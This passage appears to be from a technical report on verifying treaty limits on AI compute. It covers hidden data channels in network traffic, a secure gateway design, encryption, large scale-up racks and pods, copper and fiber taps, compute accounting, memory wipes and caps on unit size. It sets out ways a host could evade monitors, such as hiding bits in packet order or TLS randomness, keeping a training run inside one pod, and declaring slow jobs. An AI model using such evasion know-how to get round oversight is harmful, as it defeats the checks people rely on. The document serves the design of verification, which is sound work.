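The number of events often matters more than the size of the field. In the streaming format, a cluster that produces 100 million tokens per second may send nearly as many packets. One free bit per packet would then carry nearly 100 Mbit/s of hidden data.

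The verifier can reduce either factor. To reduce the free bits, the parties can agree on one fixed way to write each message. Existing standards for XML and JSON, two common data formats, remove differences in spacing and order so that equivalent messages are identical. Rounding values also reduces the free bits. If a status report gives the time to the nanosecond but the verifier can confirm it only to the millisecond, the last six digits can hide about 20 bits. To reduce the number of events, the host can send fewer status reports, or send summaries instead of every temperature reading.

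The formula also applies to traffic between pods. A declared training run of the 671-billion-parameter model sends 671 billion numbers in each direction at every exchange. If the replay tolerated a change in the last bit of each number, one exchange could hide 84 GB of data. That is about nine times what a second training run of the same size would need for a compressed exchange. The second run would still need computing time on the chips, but the traffic would not reveal it. Taps on scale-out links therefore also depend on nearly exact replay.

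### The Secure Gateway Device

The edge gateway described earlier, which Cankaya and colleagues call the Secure Gateway Device, dates from April 2026. They designed it to remove as many free bits as possible from the traffic that passes through it. It combines an active warden with a hashing unit and treats outgoing traffic as follows:

- **Jointly generated random numbers.** Headers need some unpredictable values, because an outsider who could guess them might hijack a connection. These come from the coin-flip protocol described earlier.
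- **Header rewriting.** The device replaces the host's port numbers and sequence numbers with the jointly generated ones and sets unused padding to zero. It keeps a table of the changes so that replies still reach the right server.
- **Retiming.** It holds packets briefly and sends them on a fixed schedule.
- **Hashing.** It hashes the contents of the packets, but not the headers, for the content check.

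The connection table needs about 200 bytes per connection. NetWarden, the warden built on a network switch, tracked 200,000 connections at once. That would be enough for 10,000 requests per second if each request lasted 20 seconds.

Retiming packets still leaves the host some room to send hidden signals. Cankaya and colleagues consider a 100 Gb/s link on which the device releases packets every 10 milliseconds. Up to 625,000 small packets fit in each release, so the host can encode about 19 bits per release, or 1.9 kbit/s, in the number it sends. It can encode far more in their order. Eight packets for eight different users can leave in 40,320 orders, enough to encode 15 bits, and a full release contains many thousands of such groups. The device would therefore send a fixed number of packets for each connection in a fixed order. The host could then signal only by opening and closing connections.

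The host can also signal by faking breakdowns, cutting off an answer at a chosen token and blaming the hardware. With answers of up to 8,000 tokens, each cutoff can carry about 13 bits.

| Hidden channel | Estimated capacity | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Number of packets per release | 1.9 kbit/s per link | Fixed number for each connection |
| Order of packets | No estimate, but potentially very high | Fixed order |
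| Faked failures in a 200,000-GPU cluster | About 1 kbit per day | Checks for unusual failure rates |
| Model outputs from the same cluster, with inexact replay | 40 Mbit/s | Exact replay |
| Requests and files sent into the cluster | No limit | None yet |

The last row matters because users can write whatever they like, so the device has no correct version to compare their requests with. A host can hide instructions in an ordinary-looking question or an uploaded image. A gateway could in principle rephrase questions and re-encode images without changing their meaning, but this might make the answers worse, and Cankaya and colleagues leave the idea for later research. Their design therefore tries to keep results from getting out but doesn't try to block hidden instructions from coming in.

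The device exists only as a specification and a software simulation. Researchers have built its main functions separately, but no one has measured how much hidden data would get through a device that combines them.

Cankaya's research note puts the total at about 100 bit/s for a 100,000-GPU cluster after such measures. He calls the estimates behind this figure "informed guesses at best". The figure also holds only if the verifier can replay outputs almost exactly. If each token hid 0.1 bits, the cluster's outputs alone could carry 100,000 times as much. Until someone measures real traffic, 100 bit/s is better treated as a design goal than as a limit the verifier can rely on.

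### What encryption changes

Encryption hides the contents of traffic but not its volume. A bandwidth cap therefore works just as well on encrypted traffic, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest protecting the host's secrets by encrypting everything that passes through a limiter. A classifier that uses only volume and timing should also lose little accuracy. The content check needs the original data, so its success depends on who holds the keys.

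Cankaya and colleagues place their device behind the point where the operator decrypts incoming traffic. If the traffic is still encrypted there, the device can hash the encrypted data and clean up the readable headers. In that case, the host hands over the keys later.

Encryption also adds bits that the host can choose freely. When two machines open a session with TLS, the standard encryption for internet traffic, each sends the other a 256-bit random number. At 10,000 new sessions per second, a host that chose one of these numbers in each session could hide 2.56 Mbit/s, at least eight times the yardstick. Cankaya and colleagues raise the same concern about keys that the host can choose, and also suggest generating keys with the coin-flip protocol.

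The hardest case is a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip. After the session, neither the host nor the chip's manufacturer can recover the keys, so even an honest host could not answer a challenge. An active tap could decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic as it passes, but this would add complexity and probably some delay. The agreement could instead require traffic on monitored links to stay unencrypted. Customers would then lose the chip's protection against a dishonest operator, though Cankaya argues that taps at the edge could replace part of that protection by recording any data the operator takes out.

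Encryption is not yet a common obstacle to monitoring inside data centers. According to Cankaya, most leading AI systems still send data between chips unencrypted, including those that use chips from Google, Amazon and AMD. Nvidia is moving toward encrypting traffic between its chips and on the storage network, but he expects that fast encrypted links between servers will require its Rubin generation of hardware or later. A treaty written before such hardware is widespread could set the rules for who holds the encryption keys.

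## Moving communication inside the rack or pod

Taps between racks or pods do not record traffic that stays inside one. A host can therefore evade them without an undeclared cable or false counter by keeping a forbidden job's heavy communication among chips that share internal links. This would not look unusual, because developers already keep as much communication as they can inside the rack, where the links are faster. According to NVIDIA's specifications, each GPU in its current rack can exchange 3 terabytes per second (TB/s) with the other GPUs there, but only 0.45 TB/s with the rest of the data center.

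How much a host gains from this depends on how much computing fits inside one unit whose internal links the verifier cannot tap.

### The largest scale-up systems

| System | AI chips | Link speed per chip | Medium | Memory of the AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 3 TB/s | Copper | 20.7 TB |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | About 0.8 TB/s | Fiber | About 49 TB |
| Google TPU pod, seventh generation (Ironwood) | 9,216 | About 1.2 TB/s | Copper within blocks of 64 chips, fiber between blocks | About 1,770 TB |

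The speeds in the table are totals for both directions. The research firm SemiAnalysis points out that NVIDIA quotes its link speeds this way, while network engineers normally count only one direction.

NVIDIA's system fills one rack, Huawei's spreads slower chips over many racks, and Google's pod has 128 times as many chips as NVIDIA's rack. NVIDIA was making more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month in late 2026, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC*.

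NVIDIA's planned successors are harder to compare because the name NVL576 has changed meaning. In March 2025, DatacenterDynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW* described it as a single rack, due in the second half of 2027. heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026) explains that 576 was the number of pieces of silicon, since the rack was to hold 144 GPUs made of four pieces each. In 2026, NVIDIA reused the name for eight racks of 72 GPUs each, joined by copper and optical links. According to the news site The Decoder, NVIDIA has built a working prototype of this layout with older chips.

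NVIDIA still plans to release the 144-GPU rack, under the name Kyber. SemiAnalysis reported that an internal circuit board had delayed it, according to James (2026) in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*. NVIDIA denied the delay, according to Tu (2026) in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact on Nvidia's long-term rack*. For now, the largest NVIDIA unit inspectors would find in a data center is the 72-GPU rack.

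### How long one unit would need for a large training run

The time for a training run is

time = training compute ÷ (chips × peak rate × utilization).

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run. Utilization is the share of their peak rate that the chips achieve. The table assumes 40%, which is realistic for a well-run job but may be optimistic at the 8-bit precision used here. At 30%, all the times in the table would be a third longer.

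The smaller run, 2 × 10²⁵ operations, is about the size outside analysts estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The larger run, 5 × 10²⁶ operations, is close to estimates for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second.

| Unit | Peak 8-bit rate | 2 × 10²⁵ operations | 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Vera Rubin rack (72 GPUs) | 1.26 exaflops | 459 days | 31 years |
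| NVL576 as announced in 2025 (one rack) | 5 exaflops | 116 days | 7.9 years |
| Eight Vera Rubin racks (576 GPUs) | 10.1 exaflops | 57 days | 3.9 years |
| One Ironwood pod (9,216 TPUs) | 42.5 exaflops | 14 days | 340 days |

For the first row, 72 GPUs at 17.5 petaflops each give 1.26 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, and 40% of that is 5.04 × 10¹⁷. At that rate, 2 × 10²⁵ operations take about 40 million seconds. The Ironwood row uses Google's published peak of 4.6 petaflops per chip.

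A single Vera Rubin rack is therefore a poor place to hide a frontier run. The host could use one to repeat a GPT-4-sized run in about 15 months. To finish the larger run in six months, it would need at least 63 racks, which would have to exchange data over links the verifier can tap or limit. At 16-bit precision, a rack is more than four times slower and would take five and a half years even for the smaller run. NVIDIA also lists a 4-bit training rate that would cut the smaller run to 230 days, if the host could train that way without harming the model.

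A single TPU pod, by contrast, could finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in less than a year, and a tap on the links between pods would record none of the run's gradient traffic. At 16-bit precision, the run would take just under two years, which a patient state might still accept. This supports Cankaya's warning that an entire frontier run could finish inside one pod.

The eight-rack row is the same size as the 576-GPU pod in MIRI's side-channel study. With Vera Rubin racks, an enclosure around such a pod would still hide a two-month training run the size of GPT-4's. It would delay the larger run by years unless that run used several pods.

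Many useful violations are also much smaller than a pretraining run. In one rack, a host could train a finished model for another 10²⁴ operations in 23 days, or run a permitted model for a forbidden purpose. Scale-out taps miss both, whatever the size of the data center.

### Can one rack pretrain a frontier model?

In an April 2026 research note, Cankaya writes that a single NVL576 rack could pretrain a current frontier model. The single rack that NVIDIA announced in 2025 would need about four months for 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the claim is reasonable for a model of GPT-4's size. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take the rack almost eight years. By the time of the note, NVIDIA was also using the name for an eight-rack system. If each GPU in that system keeps the speed announced in 2025, the larger run would take about two years.

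The rack's memory may make the claim look stronger than it is. Ordinary training needs roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter for the weights, the gradients and the running averages that guide each update. A model with 2 trillion parameters would therefore need about 32 TB, plus working space. Glenn Lockwood's public notes on computing hardware list either 365 TB or 150 TB for the 2025 design, depending on which NVIDIA slide is correct.

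The higher figure probably includes slower memory attached to the CPUs. In the Vera Rubin rack, the 75 TB that NVIDIA has called "fast memory" combines 20.7 TB on the GPUs with up to 54 TB on the CPUs. The 2025 design also had 144 GPUs with 1 TB each, which fits the lower figure. Even 150 TB would hold more than four copies of the 2-trillion-parameter model, but the extra memory would not make the chips faster.

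Inspectors should use a unit's memory capacity to judge which models it could run in secret, because a rack that can hold a model can answer questions with it immediately. They should use the formula above to judge which models the unit could train.

### Why copper cannot be split passively

Unlike a glass splitter in a fiber, a simple branch in a fast copper link reflects part of the electrical signal back into the wire, and the signal has little strength to spare.

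The newest copper links send 224 Gb/s over each lane by switching among four voltage levels. According to Cankaya, the signal can lose up to 45 decibels on the way, leaving about one part in 32,000 of its power. A specialized processor must correct the distortion before it can tell the four levels apart. Any tap would need the same processing, so it has to be an active electronic device.

NVIDIA itself seems to have struggled with these links. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* reports that the company cut the planned speed per Rubin GPU from 3.6 to 3 TB/s, apparently because the signal was not clean enough at the higher rate.

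Optical links inside pods can be difficult to tap too. Google's links carry traffic in both directions on one fiber and have little light to spare for a splitter. Within each block, Google's chips communicate over copper. Huawei's system uses fiber throughout, so splitters might work there, but a verifier would first have to measure how much light the links can lose.

At higher speeds, the monitor's share of the light becomes too weak for a simple receiver. By Cankaya's figures, a 10% splitter on a typical 400 Gb/s link gives the monitor 0.1–0.2 milliwatts per lane, and the best simple receiver he cites for that signaling rate needs about 0.11 milliwatts. At twice that signaling rate, the best simple receiver needs about 0.33 milliwatts, so the monitor would need an optical amplifier or a more sensitive type of detector.

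SemiAnalysis (2026) describes the eight-rack NVL576 as the first NVIDIA scale-up system with co-packaged optics, in which the parts that produce and receive light sit right beside the chip. Verifiers could tap the fiber between its racks, but the copper inside each rack would remain out of reach. They would have to negotiate suitable light levels before the manufacturer fixed the design, because technicians cannot swap the optics as easily as they can plug-in transceivers.

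### Ways to monitor or limit a single unit

| Response | What it would reveal or prevent | Cooperation needed | What has been tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying inside the switch chip | Samples of traffic among the rack's GPUs | Switch manufacturer | Design idea only |
| Signal retimer with a monitoring output | Samples from the links that have one | Retimer and server manufacturers | Retimers exist, but without the output |
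| Storage and edge taps | Models, data, instructions and results that cross the boundary | Host | Separate components and simulations |
| Power and other analog sensors | Roughly how much work the chips did, and perhaps what kind | Host | Single GPUs in laboratories |
| Memory wipes | Removes hidden models and training runs from memory | Host | A first test by Amodo Design |
| Limit on the size of a unit | Prevents large runs inside one unit | Host, and sometimes the manufacturer | Bandwidth limits on four GPUs |

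### Copying traffic from copper links

In an NVL72 rack, GPUs communicate through switch chips, where the traffic is already in digital form. Cankaya suggests modifying these chips to copy a sample of it to a monitoring port. He expects the extra circuits to take up very little of the chip and add no delay to the live traffic. Because all communication between the GPUs passes through the switches, this would give the verifier access to every path over the rack's internal links.

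The samples would still be large. Copying 0.01% of the rack's 216 TB/s would produce about 21.6 GB/s. One programmable chip could hash that much, but storing the data itself would require nearly 1.9 petabytes of space a day. The verifier would have to sample less or have the host recreate the data for each challenge.

Only the switch manufacturer can make this change, because nobody else can modify its proprietary chip. Cankaya expects at least a year of preparation before production. During that year, at more than 1,000 racks a month, NVIDIA would ship at least 12,000 racks with about 860,000 GPUs. Even the modified racks might not be trustworthy, because a state could pressure a domestic manufacturer to make the switch omit certain traffic, much as a host could falsify the output of an ordinary mirrored port.

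The method also does not work within a TPU block, where chips connect directly to their neighbors and there is no central switch to modify.

A retimer is a small chip that receives a weakened signal, recovers the bits and sends out a fresh copy. The verifier could place retimers in the copper links and read the recovered bits. Retimers for 224 Gb/s lanes were due to enter production in the third quarter of 2026. Standard models do not make the recovered bits available outside the chip, so the manufacturer would have to add an output for them.

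Adding retimers to an existing rack would be laborious because an NVL72 rack contains about 5,000 copper cables, according to Lockwood. Current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds each time a signal passes through one, and Cankaya expects those for 224 Gb/s to add more. This delay would somewhat slow chips that constantly wait for one another's results. The retimers would also take up space and use power, and a failed one would interrupt its link.

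Retimers have an advantage over modified switches in that several manufacturers could supply them and the verifier could test samples without access to the switch design. But the host would have to trust them too, since they could alter live traffic. Cankaya considers both methods costly and complex, and calls for engineering work with the manufacturers.

### What storage and edge taps would still record

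A job that stays inside a rack still needs inputs, and its results are useful only if someone can get them. Suppose the host secretly trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 8.3 trillion tokens. This takes about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. At two bytes per token, the training text is 16.6 TB. If it arrived evenly over the 459 days, the rack would receive about 3.3 Mb/s. The finished weights would add 800 GB going out.

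Complete records from the storage and edge taps should expose training text entering the rack and a new model leaving it. But the host could load the text before monitoring began, because the rack's ordinary processors can have up to 54 TB of memory, in addition to any drives. A declared model could also generate the text inside the rack. The host might also leave the new model in the rack, ask it questions there, and hide the answers in permitted traffic.

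Cankaya treats secret work inside a copper rack as perhaps the worst case for the verifier, but still thinks storage and edge taps provide most of the protection needed. That seems right for training if inspectors clear the memory and drives at the start. When the host secretly uses a model already in the rack, the protection depends almost entirely on how little data can leak through the edge.

These taps need the host's permission and physical access to the building, but no change to the AI chips. In Cankaya's later working paper, frontend taps are the default source of evidence, and the two sides negotiate how large each monitored unit may be.

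### Compute accounting and power measurements

A verifier that cannot see inside the rack can still try to show that the chips had no time for secret work. MIRI's 2024 report calls this compute accounting. The operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, and the verifier reruns a sample of the jobs and checks whether enough chip-hours remain for a violation. Baker and colleagues would use analog sensors, such as power meters, to estimate total chip use and compare it with the declared jobs.

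At 7 petaflops of useful work per GPU, the 2 × 10²⁵ run takes about 794,000 GPU-hours. A Vera Rubin rack provides about 631,000 GPU-hours a year. If the accounts can be wrong by 5%, a host that used all of that margin for secret training would need 25 years to finish the run in one rack. Spreading the work over many racks would put its traffic back on the tapped links.

The same 5% error is a serious gap in a TPU pod because it amounts to 461 chips, which could finish the smaller run in about nine months. Reducing the error to 1% would extend that to 3.7 years. The larger run would take almost 19 years even with a 5% error.

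A power meter can probably measure the electricity accurately enough. NVIDIA plans on 100 megawatts for 40,000 Rubin GPUs and the equipment around them, or about 180 kilowatts per rack. Five percent of that is 9 kilowatts, which ordinary meters can easily measure. But the verifier lacks a reliable estimate of how much power the declared job should use.

The host can exploit this by declaring a slow version of a job. If it claims a job needs 100 hours but an efficient program needs 60, the host has 40 hours for other work. Baker and colleagues say it is an open research problem to estimate how fast a declared workload could run and how much power it should draw. They also want tests that detect code and data designed to pass partial reruns while hiding other work.

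Sensors might also show what kind of work the chips are doing. MIRI considers this difficult against a state, but more feasible if the verifier has temporary access to the code, because it can then record correctly labeled examples of the declared jobs. The power tests described earlier did well when a probe measured one H200 GPU at a time. A rack meter measures the combined power of 72 GPUs, so secret work on a few of them would be much harder to recognize. The verifier might need a sensor on every server or chip.

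In his working paper, Cankaya argues that totals such as the number of operations or the split between training and inference are not enough to detect covert use, because they cannot show whether a permitted model answered a forbidden question. He therefore uses resource accounting to supplement network records.

### Memory wipes and memory challenges

A memory wipe removes anything the host has hidden in a rack. The verifier sends enough random data to fill the memory and then asks for a hash of all of it. Random data cannot be compressed, so a rack that stores all of it has no room for a secret model. The data has to come from outside the rack, because if the rack generated it from a short starting number, the host could recreate parts on request and use the memory for something else.

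Filling the GPU memory of a Vera Rubin rack over one 400 Gb/s link would take about seven minutes. Filling the 54 TB of CPU memory as well would bring the total to about 25 minutes, and filling any drives would add more time. If the verifier did the 25-minute fill once a week, the rack would lose about 0.25% of its time, not counting the time to reload the declared job.

Wipes are especially useful against long training runs. The 400-billion-parameter model takes up about 6.4 TB during training. The host would have to move this data out of the rack before each wipe and bring it back afterward, or lose its progress since the last saved copy. The storage taps would record this traffic. If the wipes came without warning, the host would have to save copies regularly.

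The wipe fails if the host has an undeclared cable to storage elsewhere, or drives that the wipe did not cover. It also does little against misuse of a declared model, because the host can legitimately load the model again afterward. Amodo Design's first test is an early step. A treaty system would need to show that a state could not keep even a small part of the memory out of the wipe.

In a memory challenge, the host commits to what is in the rack's memory at a moment the verifier chooses, while the rack keeps working. The verifier later reruns the declared job and checks whether it would have produced the same contents. Cankaya treats this as an optional second source of evidence alongside the taps.

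The host's own software reads the memory, so it could report what the declared job should have contained while the chips did something else. Cankaya suggests the verifier could supply fresh random numbers for the host to combine with the job's intermediate results in real time. The host could not then prepare the answer in advance, but it could still produce it by running the declared job on part of the rack.

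### Limits on the size of a unit

The parties could also agree to cap the peak computing speed of any group of chips with fast, unmonitored links. By the formula, if a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations must take at least three years at 40% utilization, the cap is about 13 exaflops. That is the combined peak speed of about 750 Rubin GPUs or 2,900 Ironwood TPUs.

Current NVIDIA racks are well below this limit. NVIDIA also plans to sell prewired groups of seven racks, according to MarketBeat, and each group, with 504 GPUs, would be within the limit. The eight-rack NVL576 would exceed it, reaching about 20 exaflops at the speeds announced in 2025. Google would have to divide a full Ironwood pod into at least four parts and put taps or bandwidth limits on the links between them. For a pod of ordinary design, operators could do this by changing the connections between blocks, but they would lose some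 efficiency on the largest jobs.

A limit on operations per second would last longer than a limit on the number of chips. NVIDIA projects that the Vera Rubin rack can train some models with a quarter as many GPUs as its predecessor. But even that limit would need regular revision because, as MIRI warns, better algorithms reduce the computing needed for the same capability.

The tests that Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran on four GPUs support the idea of limiting bandwidth around a group of chips, but nobody has tried it on a unit close to 13 exaflops. Bandwidth limits also become impractical when they are meant to slow smaller runs. A unit could contain only about 30 Rubin GPUs, less than half a rack, if a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations had to take three years. An agreement with a threshold that low would have to allow larger units and rely on accounting, memory wipes and taps at the boundary.
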